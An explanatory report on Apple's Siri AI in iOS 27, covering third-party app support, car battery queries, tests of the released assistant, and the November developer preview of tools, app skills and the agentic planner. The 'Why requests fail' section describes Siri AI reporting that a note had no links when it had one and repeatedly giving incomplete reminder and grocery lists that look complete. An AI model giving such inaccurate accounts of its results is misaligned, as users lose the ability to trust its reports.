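Apple presented a much more positive picture at its September launch event. PhoneArena's account lists actions in more than 300,000 apps, including WhatsApp, Audible, Outlook and Tripadvisor, but doesn't specify what Siri AI can do in each app or how many of them use schemas. Apple's predefined categories don't include travel, so Tripadvisor probably supports only searching, fixed phrases or both. The total may well include many apps that offer only older kinds of Siri actions.

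That could also explain why WhatsApp appears on Apple's list after failing in the New York Times report. Siri AI might be able to send a WhatsApp message through an older connection but not search the user's chats. WhatsApp may also have added support in the days between the two reports, but neither report confirms either explanation.

The largest companies have a commercial reason not to connect their apps fully to Siri AI, because their customers may then stop using the companies' own assistants. Amazon is promoting its Alexa+ assistant, and Google already lets people search Gmail by talking to Gemini. Google and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, declined to discuss their plans with the New York Times.

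Smaller developers have less to protect, but Siri AI could make it harder for them to charge for their own AI features. Eric Seufert, who writes about the app business, told the newspaper that developers would also ask how much their relationship with customers would suffer. David Barnard of RevenueCat, which helps apps manage subscriptions, expected support to range from simply opening an app to deep integration. The analyst Carolina Milanesi thought this mix was the worst outcome for users, because people who don't know what an assistant can do tend to stop asking.

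## Car apps in iOS 27 beta 3

Apple's predefined categories don't include cars, but in July 2026 a few people testing the third beta of iOS 27 got Siri AI to read an electric car's remaining charge from a third-party app. Apple, which released the beta to developers on July 6, had not announced this ability. MacRumors' *Apple Seeds Third iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 Betas to Developers* summarized the main Siri AI features that day without mentioning car apps.

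### What the testers found

A day later, Lovejoy (2026) gathered the first results in *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps*. Max Weinbach and a user called Alex in Colorado got answers about their Teslas through Tessie, an independent app for Tesla owners, and Jace Craft-Miller got one through Ford's app. Siri asked for permission to access the app, then fetched the figure. Lovejoy doesn't quote the permission request, so it is unclear whether Siri asks once or every time.

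Tesla's own app did not appear to work, even though it reports on the same cars as Tessie. Lovejoy's colleague Fernando Silva also tried with his electric car, without success. Lovejoy doesn't name the make or the app, so Silva may have been using an app that had never supported Siri.

Cult of Mac's *Siri AI can now talk to your iPhone apps* covers the same results. It mentions "at least one tester" who couldn't reproduce the feature. That tester may well be Silva, so the two articles together provide only one small body of evidence. The article's picture is credited to Weinbach, X and ChatGPT, so it doesn't reliably show what was on anyone's screen.

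The successes therefore come from three people, two apps and one kind of question. Nobody reported Siri AI locking a car, warming it up or changing anything else about it. Siri AI can only repeat the figure the app gives it, so the information may not be "live", as Cult of Mac called it. One owner on a Ford forum complained that FordPass, Ford's app, sometimes showed the charge three or four hours late.

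### The old Siri could do this too

That complaint comes from *Ford Pass update IOS*, a thread among owners of Ford's electric Mustang Mach-E from around June 2025, a year before Apple announced Siri AI. Several of them were already asking the old Siri for their car's charge. Siri asked one owner which app to use. Another got the same question and found it annoying, because they still had Tesla's app on their phone from driving a friend's car. This owner then asked for the "Ford Pass battery level" and got the iPhone's battery level. "What's my car battery level in FordPass" finally worked.

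The ability reported in beta 3 was therefore new only for Siri AI, which may have had it before beta 3. Neither article mentions anyone asking the same question in the second beta and failing. Tom's Guide's *I just tried Siri AI in the iOS 27 CarPlay beta*, published in late June, has little bearing on whether Siri AI could already read a car's battery. It concluded that Siri AI was "just not there yet" at getting information from third-party apps, but the reviewer had asked about a traffic jam. Siri listed roadworks and closures, when the real cause was a crash involving four trucks.

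### App Intents or SiriKit

Cult of Mac wrote that the feature was "apparently" based on App Intents. It cited Apple's general description of the framework, which doesn't cover how Ford or Tessie built their apps.

The explanation is doubtful because Apple's rules at the time required a schema for Siri AI to act on a freely worded request, and Apple still listed no schemas for cars in late August. A car app could still have used App Shortcuts, which are fixed phrases that developers write. The testers may have used one of these phrases, since neither article gives their exact words.

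The main alternative is SiriKit, an older system whose fixed list of requests includes some for cars. According to Apple's *Car Commands*, an app can let Siri check or change the door locks, activate the car's signals and read its power level. Apple's *INCarCommandsDomainHandling* dates these requests to iOS 10.3 and defines the power level as the percentage of charge or fuel left, or the distance the car can still travel. When someone asks for the power level, Siri interprets the sentence and passes a standard request to a small extension of the carmaker's app. The extension checks the request, communicates with the car and returns the figure to Siri.

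Siri AI can still use much of this older system. In *Do we need to migrate SiriKit INIntent to AppIntent for Siri AI?*, a developer asked whether an existing messaging app needed changes. An Apple engineer replied that Siri AI was compatible with the intent for sending messages and "most other SiriKit intents". The engineer didn't list the exceptions, so the SiriKit explanation is plausible for cars but unconfirmed.

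jasonmarr's *Supporting legacy INAddTasksIntent and the new .reminders.createReminder App Intent schema* describes a later test, in beta 4, in which the developer of a list app that supports both SiriKit and the new schema asked Siri to add eggs to a grocery list. Siri used the new schema on a device with Apple Intelligence and the SiriKit code on a device without it. A car app had no schema for Siri AI to prefer, so the SiriKit request, if the app had one, would have been the natural fallback.

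### What Apple Maps has to do with it

Apple Maps needs to know which electric cars a user has and how much charge is left, so that it can add charging stops to a route. Apple's documentation describes a separate request for each. Maps uses the one that lists the user's cars, and "Siri does not generate this intent." Siri does make the request that reads the power level. This counts against another version of the SiriKit explanation, that Siri AI borrowed the requests Maps uses to plan routes for electric cars.

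The power-level request can work in an app even if the list request doesn't. In *INListCarsIntent and all new EV methods*, the developer of an electric-car app describes using the power-level request to give Siri the car's charge and range. When Apple added electric-car routes to Maps in iOS 14, the developer also wrote code for the new list request, but Maps never called it.

Carmakers also connect to Maps in different ways. Porsche drivers link their car to Maps and can turn off the data sharing in the My Porsche app. Ford's *How do I use Apple Maps EV Routing for Apple CarPlay?* describes a connection that Ford developed with Apple between the car and the Apple device. This description appears in a guide to CarPlay, Apple's system for using an iPhone through the car's display, so Ford's support for Maps is weak evidence about whether its phone app can respond to Siri.

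### Checking the three apps

The evidence for SiriKit is strongest for Ford. In 2025, the owners could ask for their car's charge without naming an app, and Siri then asked which app they meant. Apple requires every App Shortcuts phrase to include the app's name, but a reply in jasonmarr's thread notes that SiriKit requests work without it. Ford's actions in Shortcuts are also consistent with SiriKit. In *More iOS shortcuts please*, CraigS found only lock, unlock and start actions on iOS 26, and wanted one that read the battery. An App Intents action for reading the battery would normally have appeared in Shortcuts, though Ford could have added one before July 2026.

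It is less clear which system Siri uses with Tessie. Tessie advertises the request "Hey Siri, lock the car with Tessie", which could use SiriKit's request for locks or a fixed phrase. Tessie's help page, *Siri*, explains how to build a shortcut and give it a personal phrase, such as "get the car ready". It also explains what to do if Siri says "I will need to access your Tessie data to do this." The beta 3 testers also saw a request for access, but Tessie's instructions don't show which system would have supplied the battery level.

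Tesla's app has a longer history with Siri, which it first supported directly in version 3.2.1. Electrek tested that support and found that Siri asked for access to the app's data the first time. After a later redesign, Drive Tesla Canada's *List of Siri commands that work with new Tesla mobile app* reported that people could lock and unlock the car and ask for its range. They couldn't open the windows or the trunk, or set the temperature. These limits match SiriKit's list of car requests almost exactly, so Tesla was very probably using SiriKit.

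Tesla then went further than Ford. Tesla Info (2023) described a wide range of Tesla actions for Shortcuts, which arrived with version 4.24.0 of the Tesla app. The app apparently also kept the older request, since in 2025 Siri was still offering Ford owners the Tesla app as a source for the charge level.

| App | Known Siri requests before iOS 27 | Actions in Shortcuts | Battery query in beta 3 |
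|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Charge level | Lock, unlock, start | Worked |
| Tessie | Locking the car | Yes, for building personal phrases | Worked |
| Tesla | Locks, range, charge level | A wide range since 2023 | Did not appear to work |

Neither explanation fits Tesla's failure well. If Siri AI was using SiriKit, Tesla's app should have worked, unless Tesla had removed support for the request since 2025. If Siri AI was using App Intents, Tesla's app, which had many actions in Shortcuts, should have been more likely to work than Ford's, which had three.

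The cause may have been the state of the car, app or phone rather than either framework. Tesla Info found that Siri often timed out before a sleeping car responded, that the app had to be open in the background, and that the phone might need to be unlocked. A tester who asked only once, while the car was asleep, could easily have concluded that the app didn't work.

The permission request is slight evidence for SiriKit, because Siri had previously asked for access to Tesla's and Tessie's data in the same way. App Shortcuts, by contrast, are "automatically available to Siri", according to an Apple engineer in *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*. But Siri AI could have introduced its own permission request for all third-party apps, and Cult of Mac pointed out that Apple uses the same pattern elsewhere in iOS.

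SiriKit is the more likely cause, particularly for Ford, but no published source settles the question. Ford or Tessie could find out for their own apps by recording which code runs when Siri AI requests the car's charge level, as jasonmarr did for the list app. Users could also have gathered some evidence by asking Siri AI to lock the car. If Siri AI was using SiriKit, that should have had a good chance of working in an app that supported it, but there are no reports of anyone trying.

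### From July to the September release

Lovejoy thought people would probably find other things Siri AI could do with third-party apps. But when Apple opened the beta to the public about a week later, MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy* still cited the lack of third-party app support as a reason Siri AI couldn't be its writer's main assistant.

By the eighth beta, in early September, Apple had a long list of known problems with Siri AI. PhoneArena's *Apple reveals Siri AI known issues and workarounds* described them and listed no problems with car apps. Two of the problems did affect drivers. Siri could be slow in CarPlay if the phone was hot or the connection was poor, and it could cut off the ends of words when reading out directions from Apple Maps. It is unclear why car apps were not listed. The battery queries may have been working well, or Apple may never have treated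 them as a feature to test.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the July tests on the released version of iOS 27. If the queries did use SiriKit, they probably still work, because Uber's and Lyft's older ride requests carried over to Siri AI. A Ford owner with a supported iPhone could easily check, but success with FordPass would not mean that Tesla's app worked.

Cult of Mac had drawn a much broader conclusion from the finding, calling the battery queries a sign that Siri AI would become "a bridge across your entire phone". In September that was still far from true, because most apps outside Apple's categories supported only fixed phrases or older SiriKit requests. Apple took a large step in that direction in November, when it let any developer start testing an app's own actions with Siri AI.

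The evidence therefore did not fully support the forecast. If SiriKit handled the battery queries, they came from a fixed list that Apple had drawn up years earlier, which did not let drivers open a window or warm the car. Apple was also steering developers away from SiriKit. The engineer who confirmed that it still worked warned that apps relying on it would miss many of the new features, and recommended adding schemas. Carmakers could not follow that advice for battery queries because Apple had not written a schema for those queries.

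## Tests of the released assistant

The technology writer David Pogue used the Siri AI beta through the summer of 2026. The week Apple released the finished version that September, he gave it 125 requests to see how often it got things right. Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, described some surprising successes and a few failures. Snell wrote that the failures showed where Apple needed to improve, especially in connecting Siri AI to more apps, including Health.

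Snell didn't give a success rate. Pogue (2026), in *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, later summed up his own result as "*so* much better than you think". Christoffel (2026) covered the same trial in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*. Christoffel describes the list as prompts that Pogue tried, so the "100+" in the headline may include failures. If more than 100 of the 125 requests did work, the success rate was above 80 percent.

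It is also unclear how many of the 125 requests changed something in an app. Pogue illustrated their range with "What's my driver's license number?" and "What are people waiting on me for?", which only require Siri AI to find information. Siri AI could do very well in a trial made up mostly of such questions, even if the trial barely tested its ability to take actions.

### One day of requests

Pogue's follow-up gives a better idea of the mix of requests. It describes 14 he made over about 24 hours, on a hectic day he picked to show what Siri AI could do. Eleven asked for information, such as a flight time or his hotel loyalty number. The other three asked Siri AI to do something, and all three worked.

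Pogue tested the bill-splitting feature that Apple had announced in June without explaining how it worked. He photographed a restaurant bill and said "Split the bill". The phone read the prices, but he had to tap who had ordered what before it added up each person's share. He doesn't mention collecting the money through Apple Cash, the step where a mistake would cost the most.

The next evening, a server used Pogue's phone to take a picture of him and his wife, and he said "Send this to Nicki." Siri AI sent it. This was easier than "send Anna the photos from Saturday" because the photo was already on the screen. Siri AI also seemed to have already identified Nicki, since earlier that day it had found an email about her and referred to her as his wife, Nicole. Pogue doesn't mention which app sent the photo or whether Siri AI asked him to confirm. The third action was correcting "except" to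 "accept" in dictated text.

Both failures were searches. Siri AI couldn't find a photo of Pogue with Tim Cook, and when he asked for the closest food of any kind, it directed him to a vending machine inside a locked federal building.

Three successful actions are weak evidence of reliability. If Siri AI failed at half of all actions, it would still have a one-in-eight chance of succeeding at all three.

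### Successes and complaints from other users

*iOS 27 Review* (Moren, 2026), published on the day of the release after Moren had used the beta for months, describes two other successful actions. While driving, Moren asked for an episode of the podcast *The Rest Is History* about the American Revolution, without knowing its title. Siri AI reported that it had found one and played it when Moren said "Play that". Moren also had a web page open with an upcoming flight, and Siri AI added the flight to the calendar when asked.

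The released version could act in at least some third-party apps. *Siri Successes and Failures* (podfeet, 2026) describes using Siri AI on long walks to send messages through Telegram. It usually sent them, but by late October it had started replying "I'm sorry, but I can't send a Telegram." It also usually created reminders set to appear when the user got home, but sometimes required the user to unlock the iPhone first. The user was wearing an unlocked Apple Watch each time and found no pattern in when this happened.

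Many of the complaints after the release concern simple commands that the old Siri had handled for years. In *Siri is broken*, davep (2026) describes using Siri mostly to set timers and reminders on an Apple Watch, which had been almost instant. After the upgrade, these commands took about 20 seconds when they worked, but more often Siri timed out or replied that the main device wasn't available. In *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, Heer (2026) found Siri AI very capable but had to wait several seconds for it to pause audio. With HomeKit, Apple's smart-home system, podfeet waited 5 to 10 seconds before the command to open the garage door was sent.

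None of the three identified the cause of the delays. davep noticed that the watch no longer seemed to handle speech by itself, which would explain some of the delay there but not on the iPhone. Siri AI may also be using a larger model than these commands need. People are likely to notice delays more with actions than with questions. Few would mind waiting 10 seconds to learn when a package will arrive, but if Siri AI takes 20 seconds to set a timer, setting it by hand is faster.

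*Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* (Stinson, 2026) collects complaints from Reddit. One user asked Siri AI to tick off items on a grocery list and then read out the remaining items. It ticked off the items, but the user discovered at home that it had omitted some when reading out the rest. Others couldn't get it to turn on lights, read messages while the phone was locked, or recognize commands in their accent. Users can return to the old assistant by turning Siri off in the settings, turning it on again and choosing Siri Classic.

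Viticci came to like Siri AI more than he had expected, calling it "a breath of fresh air" in his September review despite its weaker models. He had wondered whether it was passable only because it could use app connections that were unavailable to rival assistants. That access may matter more than the quality of the model to someone who just wants to move a meeting.

### What changed after the betas

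Viticci's July column for MacStories, based on a month with the beta, has the most detailed list of failures. Other early testers had much better results. In June, a Cult of Mac writer repeated Apple's three biggest keynote demonstrations with their own data, and Siri AI did as well as it had for Apple in nearly all the tests. OODA Loop's *I tried Siri AI, and so far it actually works* quotes a tester who could add a whole list of soccer games to the calendar at once.

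In July, Christoffel (2026) was just as positive in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, but wrote as a self-described casual user who mostly uses AI in place of a search engine. In *A Hopeful Word on the New Siri*, Sparks (2026) reported that Joanna Stern had spent a week with the beta and found it very good. Sparks agreed, but wanted more third-party apps to support the new Siri.

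The table pairs similar tasks that different people tried before and after the release.

| Task | July beta | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an email from summer 2025 | Missed the right one (MacStories) | Found a thank-you for a donation (podfeet) |
| Setting timers | Set several with one command (MacStories) | About 20 seconds, or timed out (davep) |
| Changing or finding settings | Gave up without explaining (Engadget) | Couldn't turn on a feature, but suggested it (podfeet) |
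| Finding photos | Found passport headshots (Engadget) | Found Apple Park, missed Tim Cook (Pogue) |
| Acting in a third-party app | Created a note in Drafts (MacStories) | Usually sent Telegram messages (podfeet) |

Apple may have improved email search over the summer, but we can't tell from the table. The testers had different phones and mailboxes, and one email may have been easier to find. Timers seem to work less well after the release, though davep may have run into a fault that most users never saw.

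### Why requests fail

Some failures happen because the phone hasn't finished indexing its contents. Engadget reported that this could take several days after the upgrade, and that Apple suggested leaving the phone plugged in for longer. Until indexing finishes, Siri AI may not find a message that is on the phone, and it can't forward an email that it can't find. Test results from the first few days therefore depend partly on how much the phone has indexed.

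Engadget's reviewer could find the delivery messages only through Apple's Mail app, probably because of a different problem. The Gmail app didn't yet work with Siri AI, so waiting longer would probably not have helped.

Siri AI couldn't find Pogue's missing photo because he hadn't named Tim Cook as a person in his photo library, so there was no label to search for. It easily found photos of him at Apple Park.

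Siri AI also fails when an app doesn't offer the action a person wants. Mayo (2026), in *The New Siri AI*, found in August that Siri could fairly reliably pick and run an action that existed. For example, Mayo could look at a place in Maps and tell Siri to add it to the calendar for the weekend, and Siri did so without further help. If the action didn't exist, Siri refused and often listed the steps for doing the task by hand. Mayo found the same limits in Apple's own apps and in the system settings.

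In October, Siri AI suggested that podfeet turn on Voice Control, an accessibility feature, to dictate a note with pauses, but Siri couldn't turn it on. In *Siri AI Beta* (2026), a collection of early accounts, John Voorhees writes that Siri could play a song in Apple's Music app but couldn't access most of the app's detailed information about its music. Apple already made that information available to AppleScript, though, its older automation language for the Mac.

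Siri AI can also choose the wrong item. In July, MacStories asked it to find the latest screenshot and use a shortcut to put a frame around it. It picked an older screenshot, but it couldn't carry out the two steps in sequence, so the wrong image wasn't changed. Siri AI also included a task from the wrong section of a Reminders list.

Clear cases of a misunderstood request are rarer in these accounts. One example is Siri AI's failure to handle some users' accents. The refusal to "send a Telegram" may be another, since podfeet wondered whether Siri AI had interpreted this as a Western Union telegram. Asking it to "send a message in the Telegram app" would be a quick test. If that also failed, the connection to the app would be the more likely cause.

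None of these testers describes Siri AI falsely claiming to have sent a message or changed an appointment, which would be the most worrying kind of failure. The nearest cases involve information. Siri AI told MacStories that a note contained no links when it contained one. When asked for overdue reminders, it gave an incomplete list, apologized when challenged, and then gave an incomplete list again. The shopper in Stinson's article had the same problem after the release. Such errors are easy to miss because a partial list looks like a complete one, and few people check a task that seems to have worked.

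Users often can't tell which cause applies. When MacStories asked for the notes in a folder and got an empty list, the index may have been incomplete, Notes may not have offered a way to search by folder, or the model may have made a mistake. Each of these would produce the same empty list. Timeouts and unexpected prompts to unlock the phone have other causes, because they can interrupt a request that Siri AI has understood.

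### Limits of these tests

Nearly everyone who tested Siri AI chose their own requests. Pogue wanted to show a useful day, and the Reddit users had a reason to complain. Experienced testers also learn what it can do and may stop making requests that will fail. Mayo described Siri AI as competent at actions as long as the user knew which ones it could perform, but ordinary iPhone owners usually don't know this.

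Few testers repeated their requests, although the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. MacStories sometimes got an error after speaking a question and then a good answer after typing the same question a few seconds later. The shopper was an exception and repeatedly got the same incomplete list, which suggests a consistent fault in how Siri AI read that list.

Heer's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* is a rare test that reused old requests, trying the first beta in June 2026 with queries from eight years before. Siri AI flawlessly handled a request for a romantic Italian restaurant "near my office", a phrase that had always confused the old Siri on Heer's phone. But this was again mainly a test of understanding and search.

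Software updates also make results go out of date quickly. On podfeet's Mac, opening an old conversation in the Siri app sometimes made windows from unrelated apps appear, but the problem was gone by macOS 27.2.

### Comparisons with other assistants

Nobody seems to have published a systematic measurement of how reliably Siri AI carries out actions, or a comparison with a rival on the same set of actions. The published comparisons with ChatGPT are small. *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions* (Grabham, 2026) compared their answers, and TechRadar's *Siri AI vs ChatGPT* tried five tasks that its writer normally gave to ChatGPT's voice mode. MacStories asked Siri AI and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's assistant for longer tasks, when its staff had taken time off the previous summer. ChatGPT Work found the weeks in a minute, while Siri AI couldn't give a date.

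An older study offers a better model because it recorded separately whether an assistant understood a question and whether it answered correctly. MacRumors (2018) reported that the investment firm Loup Ventures had asked Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana 800 questions each. Siri understood 99 percent and answered 78.5 percent correctly, up from 66.1 percent in April 2017. By these figures, Siri misunderstood only about 8 questions and understood about 164 others that it didn't answer correctly. A single success rate would not have shown that Siri had understood most of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

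A test of actions would need more than two scores. Suppose the request is "move my dentist appointment to Thursday at three". The tester would record whether Siri AI understood the request, chose the calendar app, found the right appointment and changed the time. The tester would then check in the calendar that the old entry was gone and nothing else had moved, and compare the result with what Siri AI reported. Changing the wrong appointment should count as worse than refusing the request.

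To make the test repeatable, the researchers could fill several phones with the same invented contacts, messages and appointments. They would fix the wording of each request and the definition of success in advance, then restore the original data after every attempt. They would also need to record:

- the phone model, the versions of iOS and the app, and the time since installation
- whether the phone was locked, and whether the tester spoke or typed
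- how long the action took, and any questions Siri AI asked before carrying it out

Tests should include impossible requests, which the assistant should refuse, and ambiguous ones, such as a message to "Anna" on a phone with two Annas, where it should ask for clarification. A rival assistant should get equivalent apps and data and the same requests, including some that its developer's own apps don't support.

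The test would also have to be large. An assistant that succeeds 95 percent of the time makes half as many mistakes as one that succeeds 90 percent of the time, but by the usual statistical standards, telling them apart reliably requires testing each on more than 400 different requests. Repeating one request 400 times would only measure how well the assistant handles that request.

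## The November 2026 preview that opened Siri AI to any app

On November 3, 2026, Apple dropped the schema requirement that had kept most apps out of Siri AI. Apple opened the Siri AI Developer Preview, in which any app can offer actions of its own design, with the first betas of iOS 27.3, iPadOS 27.3, macOS 27.3 and visionOS 27.3. In *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*, Tsai (2026) quotes Apple's examples of checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order, none of which fits the 13 categories that worked in September.

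Siri AI can now also find anything an app has put in the Spotlight semantic index, with or without a schema. For example, the developer of a hiking app no longer has to wait for Apple to define a schema for trails. Viticci called the change "a major reversal" for an update in the middle of Apple's yearly cycle.

### How an action becomes a tool

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, programmers give it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. When a tool fits the request, the model writes the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. Ordinary software then runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, which can answer the user or call another tool. Voorhees compares Apple's system to MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard that coding assistants such as Claude Code use to call outside tools.

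In the preview, the tools are app actions. The developer marks an action written with App Intents as a tool. Apple doesn't do this automatically, even for actions that already work through fixed phrases. Apple engineers explained why in an online question session, which Gubarenko (2026) summarized in *Apple Intelligence Group Lab 11/5/26*. An existing action might work for obvious requests but fail when someone words a request unusually, so Apple wants developers to test each action before they offer it. The engineers described the code change as small. Xcode, Apple's programming software, includes a Siri Integration Advisor to help with it.

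Tools also remove a limit that had frustrated Morgan, whose basketball app couldn't take all of a new player's details from a single fixed phrase. A tool can take several details from one sentence, such as "add Maya to the Tigers as a guard, number 12". If an action needs a group of details, such as the terms of a flight search, Siri can assemble them into a temporary entity.

The developer now has to do some of the work that Apple does for schemas to help Siri understand requests. According to Gubarenko, good titles and descriptions help Siri infer the right values and units. If someone asks Siri to set the bass to 4 in the loudspeaker app, and the tool describes the setting only as "value", the model has little basis for deciding whether 4 means decibels or a position on a dial. The action could pass the developer's own tests and still do the wrong thing when Siri calls it.

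In this preview, custom tools also need an internet connection, because Siri processes requests that use them through Private Cloud Compute. Siri can still perform some other tasks on the device without a connection.

### Choosing an app the user hasn't named

Suppose a user has ordered a ride, and the iPhone's lock screen shows the car's progress in a display that Apple calls a Live Activity. The user says "change the ride address" without naming the app. Benjamin Mayo reported for 9to5Mac, in a passage that Tsai quotes, that Siri will match the request to the Live Activity's app.

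Siri can use an app's custom tools only when the app is part of the current context. According to Gubarenko's summary, that happens when the user names the app, has it on the screen, has a Live Activity from it running, or makes a search that returns one of its entities. Here the Live Activity makes the ride app's tools available to the model. The model then has to match the request to a tool, but "ride address" could mean the pickup point or the destination, and the app may have a separate tool for changing each. The user also hasn't given the new address, so Siri would presumably ask for it.

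Once the model has the details, the app's own code makes the change. This code can run in an extension, a small separate part of the app, so the app doesn't have to open. Apple's engineers said extensions generally start faster than full apps, but didn't promise any particular speed.

Limiting tools by context keeps the model's choice manageable. Apple allows each app up to 40 tools, so a phone with 50 such apps could have 2,000 tools. Many of these would be nearly identical, since every shopping app is likely to have a tool for searching and another for placing an order.

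The limit also means some natural requests won't work. If the user says "order my usual coffee" while looking at the home screen, the coffee app may not be in the context, and the user would have to name it. The engineers didn't describe any setting for choosing a default coffee app. It is also unclear what happens when a request fits two apps, such as "change the address" from someone waiting for both a ride and a dinner delivery.

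For actions with schemas, Siri instead considers which app the user named and which apps they have used before. Developers can tell the system when someone performs the same action by hand, so that Siri learns, for example, which messaging app the person prefers.

### Passing content from one app to another

Apple's main example of a request across apps is "send my favorite sneakers to my partner", followed by the name of a messaging app. In the documentation that Viticci quotes, Apple describes what Siri does:

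1. It finds the sneakers that the user has added to their favorites.
2. It works out who the user's partner is and finds that person in Contacts.
3. It sends the information about the sneakers through the messaging app.

Only the first step depends on the November change, because Apple has no schema for sneakers but already had one for sending messages. The user names the messaging app but not the shop. The shop probably enters the context because the search returns its sneakers.

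The messaging app has no definition of a sneaker, so the shopping app has to supply the information in a form that other apps accept, probably text, a picture or a web link. UnicornChat did something similar with its contacts. The sneakers example suggests an answer to Morgan's question about emailing a basketball practice. The coaching app could put the practice in the index and export it as text.

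Each step can still go wrong. The user may have three favorite pairs, or both a business partner and a spouse. The shop may have sold out of the shoes since the app last updated the index.

### App skills

Some tasks require instructions as well as tools. A grocery app might have tools for finding past orders, checking stock and placing an order, but the model also needs instructions for what the shop wants done when the milk is sold out. The developer can provide these in an app skill, a set of written instructions that comes with the app.

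Skills are written in Markdown, a simple way of formatting plain text. According to Voorhees, they begin with a short block of labeled information in the YAML format. Apple follows the Agent Skills specification, which other companies' AI assistants also use. The skill below is an invented example for the grocery app.

```markdown
---
name: repeat-grocery-order
description: Repeat an earlier order, with any changes
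  the person asks for.
---

1. Use the "find past orders" tool. If the person gives
   no date, choose the latest order.
2. Use the "check stock" tool once for the whole list.
3. If an item is sold out, ask before replacing it.
4. Show the total. Do not use the "place order" tool
   until the person has agreed to it.
```

In the documentation, Apple suggests that developers use skills to explain which action to use for each step, what order to follow, how to choose between similar items and what not to do. Its engineers advised developers to refer to tools in ordinary language, as this example does, instead of by their names in the code.

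Siri starts with a list of each skill's name and description, and loads a skill's full instructions only when the skill seems relevant to the request. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and instructions for groceries would waste some of that space when the user wants to change a ride. If a skill's description doesn't resemble what people ask for, Siri may never load its instructions.

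A skill guides the model without controlling it. Gubarenko reports that skills don't guarantee the order of the steps or stop Siri from calling a tool directly. In the grocery example, Siri could place the order without showing the total, despite the fourth instruction. A careful developer would put that check in the ordering tool's code. The engineers similarly told developers to combine steps that must always happen in the same order into one tool.

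### What Viticci found in the beta

Viticci looked through the code of the first iOS 27.3 beta and found that Apple calls the software that runs this process the "agentic planner". It is what AI developers call a harness, the program around a model that gives it tools and instructions, runs the tools it picks and returns the results. Four names in the code show how the planner handles skills, roughly in this order:

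| Name in the code | What it does |
|---|---|
| `available_skills` | Lists the names and descriptions of the skills Siri can choose from |
| `view_skill` | Loads the instructions for one skill |
| `activated_skill_instructions` | Holds the loaded instructions for the current turn of the conversation |
| `get_skill_response` | Receives the skill's result or a follow-up question |

These names fit Apple's documentation and give more detail about how Siri loads a skill. They don't show how the planner decides that a skill is relevant, or what it does after a tool fails. Apple could also change the code before the final release.

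The beta came with three skills that Apple wrote for its own apps. One gives Siri instructions for selecting and editing text in Notes. In the skills for managing files, Apple explains its tools by comparing them to bash commands, which programmers type to copy, move or find files. Language models are trained on many examples of these commands, so the comparison probably helps the model use an unfamiliar tool.

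In June, a developer asked on Apple's forum how Siri AI would chain several actions to fulfill one request. The November documentation and the code mostly answer this. The model picks the next tool as it goes, with or without a skill to guide it. This makes the system flexible, but the model can make a mistake each time it picks a tool.

### Why long chains are fragile

Apple's engineers said Siri can make up to 32 tool calls within a skill. It can also chain tools without a skill, though it is unclear whether the same limit applies. Neither Voorhees nor Gubarenko reports how often a chain of 32 calls succeeds.

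The table below is illustrative and does not use measurements of Siri AI. It assumes that each step works 95% of the time, that the steps are independent, and that one failed step makes the whole request fail. The chance of success is then 0.95 raised to the power of the number of steps. The other two columns assume that Siri checks its work and retries a failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success.

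| Steps | No checking | Siri notices half of its failures and retries | Siri notices every failure and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 32 | 19% | 43% | 92% |

If steps aren't checked, a failure rate of one in 20 per step is good enough for a short request but not for a long one. To complete 32 steps 90% of the time, Siri would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

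Checking helps so much because a step then fails only if both attempts fail. If Siri detects every failure, the chance of this is 5% of 5%, or one in 400. An error message from an app is easy to detect, but a message sent to the wrong Anna is much harder, because the messaging app reports success. The incomplete lists that testers got from the released version of Siri AI were also failures of this harder kind.

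Retrying an order could buy the groceries twice if the shop's server accepted the first attempt but the confirmation got lost. The app should check whether the first order went through before it places another. Retrying is also less useful when the cause of the failure hasn't changed, as with the grocery list that came out incomplete every time.

Real steps aren't independent either, which can make long chains more reliable than the table suggests. If most failures come from one cause, such as a poor connection, they tend to occur in the same requests, and the other requests go through without any. In the extreme case, where all the steps succeed or fail together, a chain of 32 steps would work 95% of the time.

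Developers have more control over the number of steps than over the model. One example request in Apple's announcement is to archive files the user hasn't opened in over a year. If there were 200 such files and the tool archived one at a time, Siri would reach the limit of 32 calls with most of the files still unarchived. Apple's engineers recommended tools that accept many items at once, so that archiving all 200 files would take only one call. They also described a way to pass a list of the items' identifiers without loading each item in full.

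Combining steps has a similar effect. By the same calculation, a job with 12 separate choices would succeed about 54% of the time. If the developer combined them into four tools, each as reliable as one of the original steps, the figure would rise to about 81%. But the user could then ask for one of the smaller steps alone only if the developer also offered it as a separate tool.

### What developers can measure

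Gubarenko describes two kinds of tests that Apple provides for this work. App Intents Testing checks the parts that should behave the same way every time, such as whether an action runs, a search returns the right items, the content reaches the Spotlight index and the app has tagged what is on the screen. Siri Evaluations checks the model's choices: the developer writes a scenario, and the test shows whether Siri calls the right tools or skills.

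Apple recommends using them in that order, because there is little point in testing whether Siri picks the tool for placing an order if that tool's code is broken. Developers can then use Siri Evaluations to find out whether two tools have confusingly similar descriptions or the app offers too many tools. The engineers suggested making several rounds of changes and offering only as many of the 40 tools as people need.

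One developer asked whether a second AI model could judge the results, a common method for testing many answers at once. Siri Evaluations doesn't do this, but Apple supports the method in a separate framework for testing the AI features that developers build into their own apps.

The quality of the results will depend on which scenarios a developer tests and how many. A developer who knows that the tool is called "log visit" may test "log a visit to Anna" and forget that a salesperson would say "I just saw Anna". If Siri gets 20 varied requests right, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it fails less than about 5% of the time, a developer would need around 60 different requests without an error.

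The engineers didn't say how often developers should repeat the tests. Repeating them after every app or iOS update would make sense, because a new model may produce different results even when the app hasn't changed.

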